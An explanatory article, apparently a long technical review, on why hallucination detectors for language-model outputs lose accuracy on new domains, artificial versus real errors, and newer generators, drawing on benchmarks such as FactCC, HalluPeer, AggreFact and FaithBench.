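# Why hallucination detectors fail on new domains, tasks and generators

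## What a hallucination detector is and how its transfer is tested

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and automatic summaries, sometimes write fluent statements that no evidence supports. Researchers call these hallucinations. A hallucination detector is a model that takes a generated text, usually together with the document it should be based on, and marks the unsupported content. Developers use detectors to hold back bad answers, show editors which phrases need checking and compare language models. Many detectors learn from labelled examples from a particular source, such as news summaries written by a handful of models from one year. In use, they are applied to other subjects, other tasks and text from newer models. Transfer is the extent to which a detector's skill carries over to these new conditions, and a lower score on a second dataset is not enough to determine it.

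Take a short source, meaning the document against which a detector checks a text:

> The Harbour Street library reopened on Monday after a two-year renovation. The council paid the £3 million bill.

A generator, the model whose output needs checking, produces this summary:

> The library reopened on Monday after a two-year renovation. The council paid £3 million for the work, which added a children's wing.

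The source does not mention a children's wing. A sentence classifier would give each sentence a score, perhaps 0.04 for the reopening and 0.81 for the council's payment, with a higher score meaning "more likely unsupported". The reader would still have to find the error within the sentence. A span tagger would label every word and mark the last five, "which added a children's wing", as unsupported. A probe is a small classifier, trained on labelled examples, that takes as input a language model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes the text. It often outputs a single score for the whole response, such as 0.7. A prompted judge, which needs no detector training, is a general language model given the source, the summary and an instruction to find unsupported claims.

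Detector outputs that cover different amounts of text can be compared once they are converted to the same unit. Huang and Lane (2026), in *SHAM-Bench*, a collection of datasets in which people marked hallucinated spans, count a word as hallucinated if it overlaps a marked span, and a sentence as hallucinated if any marked span touches it. By that rule, the library summary has 5 hallucinated words out of 22 (23%), 1 hallucinated sentence out of 2 (50%) and 1 hallucinated response out of 1 (100%), so a hallucination rate means very little without its unit. Labels can be converted only from smaller units to larger ones, because a verdict on the whole response doesn't identify which phrase was hallucinated.

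### Unsupported is not the same as untrue

The children's wing may well exist, but a faithfulness detector checks only for agreement with the source. Factuality is agreement with the world. A summary can add a true fact that its source lacks, or faithfully repeat an error in its source.

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, divided unfaithful content into intrinsic errors, which misrepresent material from the source, and extrinsic errors, which add material the source does not contain. One summary of an article about Zac Goldsmith's campaign to become mayor of London called his rival Sadiq Khan a former mayor. This error is intrinsic because the names and offices it combines occur in the article. Another summary correctly dated the election to 2016, but the date is extrinsic because the article gives no year.

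Later definitions are slightly stricter. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) defines intrinsic content as content that contradicts the source, and extrinsic content as content that the source can neither support nor contradict. By this definition, the Khan example is arguably extrinsic rather than intrinsic, because the article doesn't confirm that he ever held the office but doesn't contradict it either. In the library case, "a three-year renovation" would be intrinsic and the children's wing would be extrinsic.

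Researchers do not agree on whether a true addition should count as an error. Maynez and colleagues noted this disagreement and favoured tolerating factual additions. Anyone designing an annotation scheme has to decide. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) had annotators give each sentence one of four labels: supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary. Supplementary sentences count as faithful in their data, but sentences labelled "not mentioned" do not.

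"Intrinsic" and "extrinsic" also have newer meanings. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes a scheme from the HalluLens benchmark in which "intrinsic" covers everything that the material supplied with the request does not support, and "extrinsic" covers conflicts with what the model should have learned in training. Under HalluLens, the children's wing would be intrinsic. Chen and colleagues keep the older meanings, as does much of the work on detectors that check a text against a source.

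### From a score to a decision

A detector of this sort is a function, usually of the form M(D, c) = z, where D is a document, c is a claim and z is a score. A threshold t turns the score into a decision. *MiniCheck* (2024), a small model that checks one sentence at a time, has this form. A high score means "supported", and a score at or below the default threshold of 0.5 means "unsupported". When several documents could support a claim, it uses the highest score. Many other detectors use the opposite but equivalent convention and flag scores above the threshold, as in the library example.

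A single value of z can depend on several facts. MiniCheck gives the example of a one-sentence summary of a broadcast interview. According to the summary, certain airlines say they can control neither the weather nor labour disputes, and experts disagree. The sentence contains four facts: the airlines' position on weather, their position on labour, and the experts' disagreement with each. In the interview, the expert concedes the point about weather and disputes only the one about labour. Three of the four facts hold, but the experts' disagreement about weather does not, so the whole sentence is unsupported. A detector can reach that verdict only by combining remarks from different places in the transcript.

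Three metrics recur in the literature. Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's accuracy on hallucinated examples and its accuracy on clean ones, ½[TP/(TP+FN) + TN/(TN+FP)]. TP and FN count the hallucinated examples it catches and misses, while TN and FP count the clean ones it passes and wrongly flags. Chance is 50%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged examples that are hallucinated) and recall (the share of hallucinated examples that are flagged). It changes with the hallucination rate even if the detector stays the same. AUROC is the probability that a random hallucinated example scores higher than a random clean one, with chance at 0.5.

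AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold t, so it can stay high on new data even when balanced accuracy falls to near chance. This happens when the detector still ranks hallucinated texts above clean ones but all its scores have shifted to one side of t.

### How training data and test data come apart

Here x is what the detector receives, the source and response together, and y is the label, hallucinated or clean. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (Calderon, Porat and colleagues, 2023) defines a domain as a joint distribution p(x, y). A distribution shift is any difference between the joint distributions in training and in use. Since p(x, y) equals both p(x) times p(y given x) and p(y) times p(x given y), a shift can come from a change in any of these four factors.

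| What changes | Notation | Common names | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The texts | p(x) | covariate shift, population shift | A detector trained on news summaries goes to work on hospital discharge notes. |
| The hallucination rate | p(y) | prior probability shift, label shift, prevalence shift | Half of the training responses contain an error, against one in fifty in use. |
| The look of an error | p(x given y) | conditional shift, manifestation shift | Training errors swap a name or a date, while real ones overstate a cause. |
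| The labelling rule | p(y given x) | concept shift, annotation shift | One team of annotators marks the children's wing and another lets harmless additions pass. |

The terminology is inconsistent. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) lists seven other terms for prior probability shift alone. The distinctions still matter because the prospects for correction differ so much between types of shift. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) works through them for medical scans. If only the population changes, a well-fitted model remains valid as long as its training data covered the new cases. If only the prevalence changes, the model can be corrected when the new rate is known. A change in how a disease shows itself can't be corrected without strong assumptions, and a change in the labelling rule may require relabelling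 the data. The same reasoning applies to text, with errors in place of diseases.

Real shifts seldom fall into just one row, partly for mathematical reasons. Suppose that a phrase occurs in 20% of hallucinated responses and 2% of clean ones, both in training and in use. If half of all responses are hallucinated, a response with that phrase is hallucinated 91% of the time. If only one response in fifty is hallucinated, the figure drops to 17%. The labelling rule has not changed, and an annotator with the source would decide every case as before. But a detector that relies on the phrase has learned a probability that no longer holds. González and colleagues point out more generally that a change in p(y) normally changes p(x) too, and that it alters the probabilities a classifier should report.

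The other reason is that, in practice, datasets differ in many respects at once. Two of the summarisation sets in SHAM-Bench differ in p(y), with hallucination rates of 3% and 46.6% of words. But the set with the low rate contains summaries by large language models, while the other contains the output of older summarisation systems, and Huang and Lane think that differences in annotation guidelines also contributed to the gap. A detector moved from one set to the other faces all four kinds of change together, so we can't tell from its score on the new set which of them made it perform worse.

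### Where the errors in a dataset come from

How an error looks depends heavily on how the dataset's creators obtained the error. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a meta-study of detection benchmarks, calls this property provenance and sorts datasets by it.

Natural errors arise while a generator does its ordinary task. For *RAGTruth* (2024), models answered questions, summarised articles and described structured records using supplied source material, and annotators then marked the unsupported spans. These range from a plainly wrong number to a substituted word with a slightly different implication. Because nobody chose the errors, such data come closest to what a detector will face in use, but dataset builders cannot control the number or type of errors.

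Elicited errors (Belikova and Rykov say "semi-natural") are also real generator errors, but researchers set up the conditions to provoke them. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (2025) introduced PsiloQA, a dataset of elicited errors in 14 languages. GPT-4o wrote questions and answers from Wikipedia passages, other models answered the questions without seeing the passages, and GPT-4o then marked the hallucinated spans by comparing each response with the reference answer and retrieved text. The method yields many real errors cheaply, but it over-represents guesses by models that lack the information. The errors a model makes when it misreads a document it was given may be quite different.

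Synthetic errors are inserted into a text, either by a rule that swaps one word for another or by a language model told to write something false. The dataset's makers can then choose the type of error and balance the classes. The labels also seem to need no separate annotation, since whoever inserts an error knows where it is. Chen and colleagues doubt that these labels are reliable. A model told to hallucinate may fail to do so, which leaves a correct text labelled "hallucinated", and the supposedly clean texts may contain natural errors that no one looked for.

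A dataset's name does not always show where its examples came from. Belikova and Rykov list the FAVA benchmark as synthetic, but Huang and Lane describe its test items as model responses with human annotations, and say that the detector of the same name was trained on synthetic data. A single project's training set can therefore be synthetic while its test set is not.

Belikova and Rykov conclude more broadly that a score describes the detector and the benchmark together. They write it as S(d; B), where d is the detector and B is the benchmark. B includes the test items, their provenance, the unit of annotation, the set of possible labels, the rule that annotators followed and the metric. A conversion step first puts the detector's raw output into B's format by applying a threshold, projecting spans onto sentences or pooling several verdicts into one. S is then the average of the metric over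 B's items. Changing any part of B can change S even when d stays the same.

Suppose a span tagger marks "children's wing" in the library summary, where the annotators marked "which added a children's wing". The tagger gets an F1 of 1 when scored by sentence. It gets 0.57 when scored by word, because it finds two of the five hallucinated words and raises no false alarms. It gets zero under a metric that requires identical spans.

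### What a sound transfer test compares

The simplest way to test transfer is to train a detector on dataset A and compare its scores on held-out examples from A and on dataset B, but the scores may differ because B is harder. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of real-world distribution shifts, gives the example of a model that locates heads of wheat in photographs. Wheat grows more densely in some regions than in others, and crowded heads are harder to tell apart wherever the training pictures were taken. A low score in a dense region would therefore persist even if every training picture came from that region.

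The way out is to hold the test data fixed and vary the training data. Calderon and colleagues give names to both comparisons, writing A→B for "train on A, test on B":

- source drop = score(A→A) − score(A→B)
- target drop = score(B→B) − score(A→B)

In their thought experiment, a model trained on A scores 90 on A and 75 on B, a source drop of 15 points. A model trained on B scores 80 on B, so 10 of the 15 points reflect harder data and the other 5 come from training on A instead of B. Suppose the first model also scores 75 on a dataset C, where a model trained on C scores 70. The source drop is again 15 points, but the transfer has not failed in any useful sense, because the first model scores 5 points higher than the one trained on C.

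Training a detector on B takes a lot of labelling, because a fair comparison needs about as many labelled examples from B as the original detector had from A. For four of its ten datasets, WILDS compromises by replacing part of the training set with examples from B, keeping the total size about the same, and testing on B alone. This may understate the performance possible on B, because one model has to fit both distributions.

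A method that requires no detector training, such as a prompted judge, provides another check and needs labels only for testing. Suppose the judge scores 82 on A and 72 on B. It was never trained on A, so the drop can't come from fitting A too closely, and B is probably harder or less consistently labeled. If the judge scores 82 on both, a trained detector's drop on B may well come from its training on A. The judge is also a practical baseline, since a trained detector that scores below it on B has no accuracy advantage there, however well it scored on A.

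Both comparisons are imperfect. A detector trained on B can learn quirks of B unrelated to checking claims, which raises its score and makes the target drop look too large. A judge may know one subject better than another. The diagnosis is fairly safe when the two comparisons agree, but otherwise someone has to read the examples.

Researchers also have to decide how to set the threshold. If they reset it with labels from B, the test no longer shows how the detector would perform on B without them. For this reason, the MiniCheck paper uses a single threshold for all datasets in its main comparison, although earlier work had often tuned one per dataset. Reporting AUROC alongside a thresholded metric shows whether the detector's ranking failed or only the threshold was wrong.

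Results for more than two datasets fit naturally in a matrix with a row for each training set and a column for each test set. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) uses six subject domains and five language models, which makes 180 pairs of training and test data. In *CHORD* (2026), the rows and columns are language models instead of subjects, so a detector is trained on the internal states of one model and tested on those of another. The diagonal holds the in-domain scores, and the other cells hold the transfer scores. Scores in the same column share test data, so differences between them come from training. Scores in the same row share a detector, but differences between them mix the difficulty of the test data with everything else that varies between the datasets. The source drop and the target drop are equal when averaged over a full matrix, because every dataset is used equally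 often for training and testing, but they can have opposite signs for a single pair.

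## Training on artificial errors and testing on real ones

A detector trained on artificial errors can be poorly matched to real ones, even on a familiar subject and task. Developers have good reason to use artificial errors, because real ones can be very rare. For *HalluPeer*, a collection of scientific peer reviews with inserted errors, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) had two experts check 1,161 authentic reviews against the papers under review. The experts found hallucinations in 20 (1.7%). At that rate, finding 1,000 real examples would require checking about 58,000 reviews.

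Real errors have to be labelled, and reliable labels are expensive. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, tried crowdsourcing labels for news summaries, found that the workers disagreed too often, and labelled 1,434 summary sentences themselves. Synthetic errors come with labels, and developers can make as many as they need for training.

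### Two early recipes

For their detector, FactCC, Kryściński and colleagues wrote rules based on mistakes they had seen in the output of summarisation systems. The rules work on single sentences from news articles. Suppose that an article also mentions an architect called Tom Webb and the year 2019, and contains this sentence:

> Councillor Ana Ruiz said she would reopen the library in May after a two-year renovation.

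| Step | Result | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the sentence | (unchanged) | supported |
| Translate it into another language and back | Councillor Ana Ruiz said that, after two years of renovation, she would open the library again in May. | supported |
| Swap a name for another from the article | Councillor **Tom Webb** said she would reopen the library in May after a two-year renovation. | unsupported |
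| Swap a number or date for another from the article | Councillor Ana Ruiz said she would reopen the library in **2019** after a two-year renovation. | unsupported |
| Swap a pronoun | Councillor Ana Ruiz said **he** would reopen the library in May after a two-year renovation. | unsupported |
| Add or remove a negation | Councillor Ana Ruiz said she **wouldn't** reopen the library in May after a two-year renovation. | unsupported |

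The program can damage the back-translated sentence in the same four ways. It also repeats or deletes a few words at random in both supported and unsupported examples, to make the detector robust to clumsy wording. From CNN and Daily Mail articles, it produced just over a million examples, half of them unsupported.

FactCC is a version of the small language model BERT trained on these examples. It reached a balanced accuracy of 74% on 503 sentences from real summarisation systems. BERT scored only about 52% when trained instead on either of two large existing datasets, one for fact-checking and one for natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another).

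Goyal and Durrett (2020), in *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment*, wanted errors that a generator might plausibly make. They used a paraphrasing model that proposes ten rewordings of a sentence and ranks them by quality, on the assumption that the lowest-ranked ones often change the meaning. Their labels apply to the grammatical links between words. Each link, or dependency arc, joins a word to another that depends on it, as "library" depends on "reopen" in the councillor's sentence. The labelling has four steps:

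1. Collect all the arcs in the original sentence and in a known good paraphrase.
2. In the three lowest-ranked rewordings, mark every arc that belongs to this collection as supported.
3. If an arc is not in the collection but does occur in the top-ranked rewording, leave it unlabelled, since it may be a legitimate way of putting things.
4. Mark all remaining arcs as unsupported.

In a check of 100 sentence pairs, these automatic labels matched manual ones 82% of the time. The recipe therefore makes the errors more natural but the labels somewhat less certain.

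### From corrupted text to real summaries

A year later, *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (Goyal and Durrett, 2021) tested both recipes against real errors in two kinds of news summary. CNN/Daily Mail summaries stay close to the wording of the article. XSum uses the opening sentence of a BBC article as the summary of the rest, and that sentence often contains information that the rest lacks.

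They first compared the artificial errors with real ones, sorting both by what was wrong (an entity such as a name or number, an event, another noun phrase, or something else such as garbled grammar) and by whether the error was intrinsic or extrinsic. In 100 XSum summaries by BART, then a state-of-the-art summarisation model, 60% of the errors were extrinsic. Only 14% of the CNN/Daily Mail summaries contained an error. Most of those errors were intrinsic and concerned events, and they typically arose when a system shortened or merged sentences. One summary described two boys as being in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in hospital after a trip there. Rule-based corruption hardly ever produces such a mistake, and nearly all of its intrinsic event errors came from pronoun swaps.

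Goyal and Durrett then trained three detectors on each type of data. One judged the whole summary, and another judged each arc. The third also judged each arc but learned from labels for whole summaries. The table gives the range of the three detectors' scores in per cent. The scores on real summaries are balanced accuracy.

| Training data | Held-out synthetic data | Real CNN/Daily Mail summaries | Real XSum summaries |
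|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail, rule-based errors | 94.8–96.4 | 72.3–76.7 | – |
| CNN/Daily Mail, paraphrase-based errors | 91.2–97.8 | 64.4–72.1 | – |
| XSum, rule-based errors | 94.3–96.1 | – | 50.9–53.6 |
| XSum, paraphrase-based errors | 95.9–97.9 | – | 51.6–54.2 |
| XSum, 2,000 human-annotated examples | – | 55.9 (best detector) | 65.6–78.7 |

Each of the first four rows compares the same detectors on synthetic and real errors. Scores on real errors are 19 to 27 points lower for CNN/Daily Mail and 42 to 45 points lower for XSum, where they are close to chance. These drops alone don't prove that training on synthetic errors caused them, because real errors might be harder for any detector.

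The XSum column shows how much the training data mattered, because every detector in it was tested on the same data. The detector that judged each arc scored 51.2% after training on rule-based errors and 78.7% after training on 2,000 human-annotated examples. The difference between those scores, its target drop, was 27.5 points. Its source drop, from held-out synthetic data to real summaries, was 43.1 points, so most of the fall came from the training data. The other 15.6 points may mean that real XSum errors are harder to detect, or that 2,000 examples were too few. The human-annotated data gave better results even though the synthetic sets were at least twenty times larger. Some of that advantage probably came from using the same labelling rule for training and testing, since both sets of labels came from the same annotation project. Detailed labels also helped, as the detector that judged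 whole summaries reached only 65.6% with the same 2,000 examples.

Goyal and Durrett tested detectors on CNN/Daily Mail after training them on real errors from XSum, and the best one scored 55.9%. The best detector trained on artificial, rule-based errors had scored 76.7% on the same test set. Unlike the XSum errors, the artificial errors came from the same news articles as the test summaries and resembled at least some of the real errors in them. We can't tell how much each difference contributed to the gap, because the articles, the style of summary, the mix of errors and the annotators all changed together.

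Changing only the summarisation system had little effect on detector accuracy. For each of four systems trained on XSum, Goyal and Durrett compared a detector trained on 200 of that system's summaries with one trained on none of them. Accuracy never differed by more than 3 points, and in three of the four cases the detector without those examples did slightly better. However, all four systems were trained on the same summaries, so they may well make the same kinds of errors.

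High accuracy on held-out synthetic data can also be a poor guide to which version of a detector is best. As training on CNN/Daily Mail went on, accuracy on synthetic examples rose steadily while accuracy on real ones fluctuated. For the CNN/Daily Mail results, Goyal and Durrett chose the version that did best on a separate set of real, labelled summaries, so even the scores in the 70s depended on some human annotation.

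### What a detector learns from artificial errors

A procedure that inserts artificial errors leaves patterns that a detector can learn to recognize. The FactCC rules, for example, choose a replacement name at random, regardless of whether it names a person or a place. One published example turns "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" into "Charlton coach Bordeaux". A reader can spot that error without seeing the article, and a detector can learn to do the same. The detector will then score well on more errors of this kind without having learned to compare a claim with its source.

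An experiment in Goyal and Durrett's 2020 paper exposed a shortcut that does use the source, but only superficially. They made errors by swapping words of the same grammatical type within a sentence, and trained a detector to judge the arcs:

- On held-out word swaps, it scored 98.5%.
- On paraphrase-based errors it scored 71.6%, slightly less than the 72.7% it would have got by calling every arc supported.
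- On sentences in which only harmless synonyms had changed, it scored 29.6%. Every arc in that test was supported, so the detector wrongly rejected about 70% of them.

This pattern comes from the training data. After a word swap, every arc missing from the source is an error, so a detector can get nearly everything right by checking whether the wording matches the source. In a real summary, though, new wording is often a good paraphrase. A detector trained on the paraphrase-based errors did much better on the synonyms (82.9%) and still scored 90.2% on the word swaps.

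Corruption rules also leave out whole types of error. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, checked 2,838 names, dates, numbers and other entities in BART's XSum summaries and found 917 that the articles did not support. Only 55 of those, or 6%, were misused information from the article, and the rest were additions. FactCC's swaps always take the replacement from the article, so they imitate only that 6%. Other mistakes are hard to write as rules. When Kryściński and colleagues went through the examples their detectors had got wrong, most involved failures of common sense, which people notice easily but no simple substitution would produce.

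Both recipes use XSum's reference summaries as examples of supported text, but Maynez and colleagues had found unsupported content in roughly three quarters of them. A detector trained on such data learns to accept many of the additions it should flag. This probably explains part of the near-chance performance on XSum, though Goyal and Durrett did not test it separately.

### Errors written or provoked by language models

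Language models can write errors that no substitution rule would produce. The FAVA detector was trained on passages in which language models had inserted and tagged errors of specified types, such as a wrong entity or an invented concept. Jing, Billa and Godbout (2024), in *On A Scale From 1 to 5*, used GPT-4o to change or add facts because their travel-company data contained too few real hallucinations. In one example, a sentence gave the cost of a booking as 1,078.84 Canadian dollars, and GPT-4o added that this was roughly the price of a new iPhone 14.

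The sentence is fluent, but the remark is so out of place that a detector could flag it without consulting the source. Jing and colleagues improved a detector by training it on errors like these, but they tested it only on clean text and more errors written by GPT-4o. The improvement therefore doesn't show how well the detector would do on natural errors.

PsiloQA elicits errors by withholding the source instead of editing errors into a text, so a detector can't find them by recognising inserted phrases. Inserting an error also records where it is, whereas elicited errors have to be labelled afterwards. PsiloQA uses GPT-4o for this, so a detector trained on the labels also learns GPT-4o's labelling tendencies.

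HalluPeer inserts errors through a more elaborate procedure. Lin and colleagues used language models and expert reviewers to build a tree of error types. The tree has nine main branches, including numbers, attribution and exaggeration, which divide into 205 specific types, such as replacing the year of a citation. Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, checks whether an error type suits a sentence from a human-written review, rewrites the sentence to include the error, and discards any rewrite that means the same as the original.

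This should produce fewer absurdities than random swaps, but the last check compares the new sentence only with the old one, not with the paper under review. A rewrite that differs from the original can therefore pass even if it is true of the paper. It would then be mislabelled, and a detector could match the label only by recognising edited prose.

Lin and colleagues tested whether their detector relied on the style of the model that inserted the errors. They trained the detector, a copy of Qwen3-32B, only on errors inserted by another copy of Qwen3-32B, and also tested it on errors inserted by Mistral-Small-3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B. On reviews from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, its F1 for whole reviews was 89.8% with Qwen's errors, 87.8% with Mistral's and 91.7% with Llama's. On reviews from another conference, ICLR, the scores were 89.1%, 87.9% and 89.2%.

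So the detector doesn't seem to depend on one model's phrasing. But all three models followed the same instructions and used the same list of error types, so any traces these left would have been in every version. Only testing on real errors can show whether such traces matter.

### Authentic errors in peer reviews

Lin and colleagues trained the detector only on errors inserted into ICLR reviews, then ran it on the 1,161 authentic NeurIPS reviews. It flagged all 20 reviews in which the experts had found a hallucination, but also 252 of the other 1,141, a false positive rate of 22.1%.

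Anyone who used this detector would have to check 272 flagged reviews, and only 20 of them (7%) would contain an error. The detector still saves work, because 889 reviews need no further check, but its flags are far too unreliable to act on automatically. A separate inspection found a similar rate, with experts confirming 11 of 200 flagged cases from a larger set of NeurIPS reviews.

| Detector | Errors found (of 20) | False alarms (of 1,141) | Flags that were correct |
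|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, trained on HalluPeer | 20 | 252 | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted only | 19 | 337 | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted only | 20 | 376 | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted only | 17 | 3 | 85% |

The comparison with the untrained version of Qwen3-32B isolates the effect of the synthetic training. Training removed a quarter of the false alarms, a solid gain on more than a thousand clean reviews. The trained model also found one more error, but that is weak evidence of better detection, because a detector that misses one error in ten would still catch all 20 in about 12% of such tests.

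Training helped much more on artificial errors than on real ones. On NeurIPS reviews with inserted errors, where about half the reviews were hallucinated, the model trained on ICLR classified 86% correctly and the untrained model 63%. On authentic reviews, their balanced accuracies work out to 89% and 83%. The trained model's advantage shrank from 23 points to 6, mainly because the untrained model did far better on real errors than on inserted ones. Much of what the detector learned was apparently useful only for finding inserted errors.

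Some of the false alarms occur because reviewers often repeat exaggerated claims from the paper, and the detector attributes the exaggeration to them. The choice of clean training examples may also have contributed. Lin and colleagues kept only reviews that agreed closely with the meta-review, the summary that accompanies the final decision, whereas the authentic test included reviews of all kinds.

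Claude Opus 4.7, a general model from Anthropic with no detector training, missed three errors but raised only three false alarms, which is the more useful result for most purposes. Lin and colleagues suggest using their detector as a first filter and leaving the final decision to a person or a stronger model.

### Deleting from the source instead of editing the response

The other successful case avoided leaving traces of editing in the response by editing the source instead. Chang, Tomanek and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics*, studied a chatbot that answers questions such as whether abortion should be legal by restating arguments supplied for both sides. Their main definition of a hallucination is an argument in the response that was not among those supplied. To make one artificially, they took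 a response without errors and deleted one of its arguments from the source. The response then contained an unsupported argument, but its text was still the chatbot's ordinary output. Goyal and Durrett (2020) had similarly deleted a run of words from a source sentence.

The detector was a language model with 62 billion parameters, adapted with 503 examples that were either error-free or contained artificial errors. On topics absent from its training data, it reached an AUROC of 0.953 for natural hallucinations of a whole argument. It scored 0.977 and 0.998 on artificial errors, depending on whether the supplied arguments had been paraphrased. A simple measure of word overlap scored only 0.840 on the natural hallucinations.

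Conditions favoured the detector because the same chatbot wrote the responses for training and testing, the task did not change, and deleting an argument produces exactly the kind of error that the test counted. Chang and colleagues also collected less clear-cut natural errors, such as a response that turned a "consensus" into "unanimity" or presented an argument for one side as if it belonged to the other. The detector had not been trained on errors of this sort, and its AUROC on them was only 0.851, not far above the 0.814 for word overlap.

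The amount of training data also mattered. When trained on only 70 examples from nine topics, the detector had an AUROC of 0.789 on whole-argument hallucinations, lower than word overlap. Adding paraphrased versions raised it to 0.828, and examples from 28 more topics raised it to 0.953.

Chang and colleagues then added 70 examples with natural errors. The score on whole-argument hallucinations fell to 0.920, while the score on the less clear-cut ones rose slightly, to 0.862. They concluded that good performance does not always require natural errors. Seventy examples are too few to rank the two kinds of training data reliably, but natural errors could probably add less here than on XSum because the artificial ones already closely matched the main test.

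## Errors made by newer generators

Natural errors make better training data than artificial ones in many settings, but they go out of date. Human labels take months to collect, and developers release new generators all the time, so a detector in use will often check text from models newer than any in its training data. Those newer models may make different mistakes from the ones the detector was trained on.

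### How the errors have changed

For the article about the Harbour Street library, a summarisation system from 2017 might have produced something like this invented example:

> The Harbour Harbour library reopened on Monday after a two-year two-year renovation, Harbur council.

*Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) gives repetition as a typical error of systems that predate the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. A reader can notice repetition without looking at the source.

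*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a more recent error. The source says that the actress Sheryl Lee appeared in the film *Cafe Society* in 2016 and "also completed the Showtime revival of Twin Peaks (2017)". A language model wrote that she reprised her role in the revival "in 2017". The annotators marked this as an error because she finished her part in 2016 and the series came out in 2017. Most readers would accept the sentence because it is fluent and both dates appear in the source.

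Other recent errors are just as small. One source gave a count of confirmed "cases" in February 2020, and the summary called them cases "of the disease", a plausible addition that the source did not support. Bao and colleagues' guide for annotators includes made-up examples of similar errors, such as overgeneralising "Penguins cannot fly" to "No birds can fly", or changing "The Earth was believed flat" to "The Earth was flat", which presents a belief as a fact.

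A capable detector also misses some errors like these. Huang and Lane looked at the output of GPT-5-mini when it was prompted to mark hallucinated spans in SHAM-Bench. It marked at least part of 75% of the 10,066 spans that people had labelled. GPT-5.4 then sorted the 2,524 missed spans by cause and attributed 64% to labelling mistakes. The largest groups among the rest were overgeneralisations (14% of all missed spans), unsupported details (11%) and misattributions (7%). These shares are approximate because no person checked the sorting.

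Newer summarization systems make less obvious errors than older ones, but most of this change doesn't show up in the usual error categories, because the systems still add and distort information in much the same proportions. Tang and colleagues found that extrinsic errors, which add information that isn't in the source, made up about half of all errors in CNN/Daily Mail summaries, falling only slightly from older systems to newer ones. In XSum summaries, the share stayed at about 70%.

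### Older and newer summarisers

To test whether this affects detectors, Tang and colleagues combined nine sets of human-labelled news summaries into a benchmark called AggreFact and grouped the summaries by the age of the system that produced them. The oldest group comes from pre-Transformer systems such as the pointer-generator network. The middle group comes from early Transformer systems such as BERTSum and GPT-2, and the newest from BART, PEGASUS and T5. Even the newest group predates ChatGPT, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

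They tested five trained detectors and four ways of prompting ChatGPT. For methods that produced a score, they used labelled validation summaries to choose a separate threshold for each dataset and age group, so a uniform shift in a detector's scores should have little effect on its accuracy. The table gives balanced accuracy on CNN/Daily Mail in per cent.

| Detector | Oldest systems | Middle group | Newest systems | Change, oldest to newest |
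|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 80.3 | 69.1 | 61.6 | −18.7 |
| SummaC-Conv | 78.9 | 69.8 | 70.3 | −8.6 |
| SummaC-ZS | 76.3 | 76.5 | 63.3 | −13.0 |
| DAE | 69.7 | 67.9 | 59.4 | −10.3 |
| QuestEval | 65.2 | 64.3 | 63.7 | −1.5 |
| ChatGPT, direct verdict | 74.3 | 64.5 | 66.2 | −8.1 |
| ChatGPT, verdict after reasoning | 66.7 | 60.4 | 49.7 | −17.0 |
| ChatGPT, score from 0 to 100 | 71.0 | 63.6 | 48.0 | −23.0 |
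| ChatGPT, rating from 1 to 5 | 71.2 | 65.8 | 55.8 | −15.4 |

The trained detectors lost about 10 points on average. ChatGPT, which had no detector training to go out of date, lost about 16 (bottom four rows). At least part of the drop must therefore come from newer errors being harder to find, rather than from failed transfer.

Harder errors are only part of the explanation, because the ranking of detectors also changed. QAFactEval and QuestEval both generate questions and compare answers. QAFactEval scored 15 points higher than QuestEval on the oldest summaries but 2 points lower on the newest. Its developers had presented it as an improvement because of its results on an earlier benchmark, which did not separate summaries by age. Old systems wrote 70% of the CNN/Daily Mail test summaries in AggreFact, so a pooled score mostly measures performance on old summaries. A developer who chooses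 the design with the best pooled score can end up with a detector specialised in outdated errors, even without training on them.

The size of the drop is rather uncertain, partly because different research teams labelled different parts of AggreFact, so the age groups differ in their annotators as well as their generators. It also depends on the scoring method. In a separate analysis of the newest group, which used a single threshold for each detector, QAFactEval scored 67.8% instead of 61.6%, while ChatGPT's direct verdicts scored 56.3% instead of 66.2%. ChatGPT's verdicts involve no threshold, so their 10-point gap probably comes from how the two analyses combined the datasets. That gap is as large as the average effect of age.

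On XSum, detector scores did not decline steadily from older to newer summarisation systems. QAFactEval scored 60.5% on the oldest systems and 65.9% on the newest, while SummaC-Conv's score barely changed (67.5% and 67.0%). All four ChatGPT prompts scored highest on the middle group of systems. Goyal and Durrett had also found that changing the summarisation system within XSum made little difference to their detector's performance.

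### A benchmark built from disagreements

For FaithBench, Bao and colleagues had eleven annotators mark the hallucinated spans in summaries by ten large language models from eight families, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. Most of the annotators specialised in hallucination detection, but they still found the work difficult. Before they discussed their differences, their agreement was in some cases no better than chance.

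The best detector, a prompted GPT-4-Turbo, reached a balanced accuracy of 57.65%. GPT-4o scored 56.3%, the best version of MiniCheck 55.0%, and GPT-3.5-Turbo 44.9%, which is worse than guessing. These scores alone are not enough to conclude that detectors have stopped working on modern text.

But Bao and colleagues chose the summaries for their difficulty. They didn't want to waste annotators' time on errors that any detector could find, so they first ran five detectors and favoured articles for which the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries.

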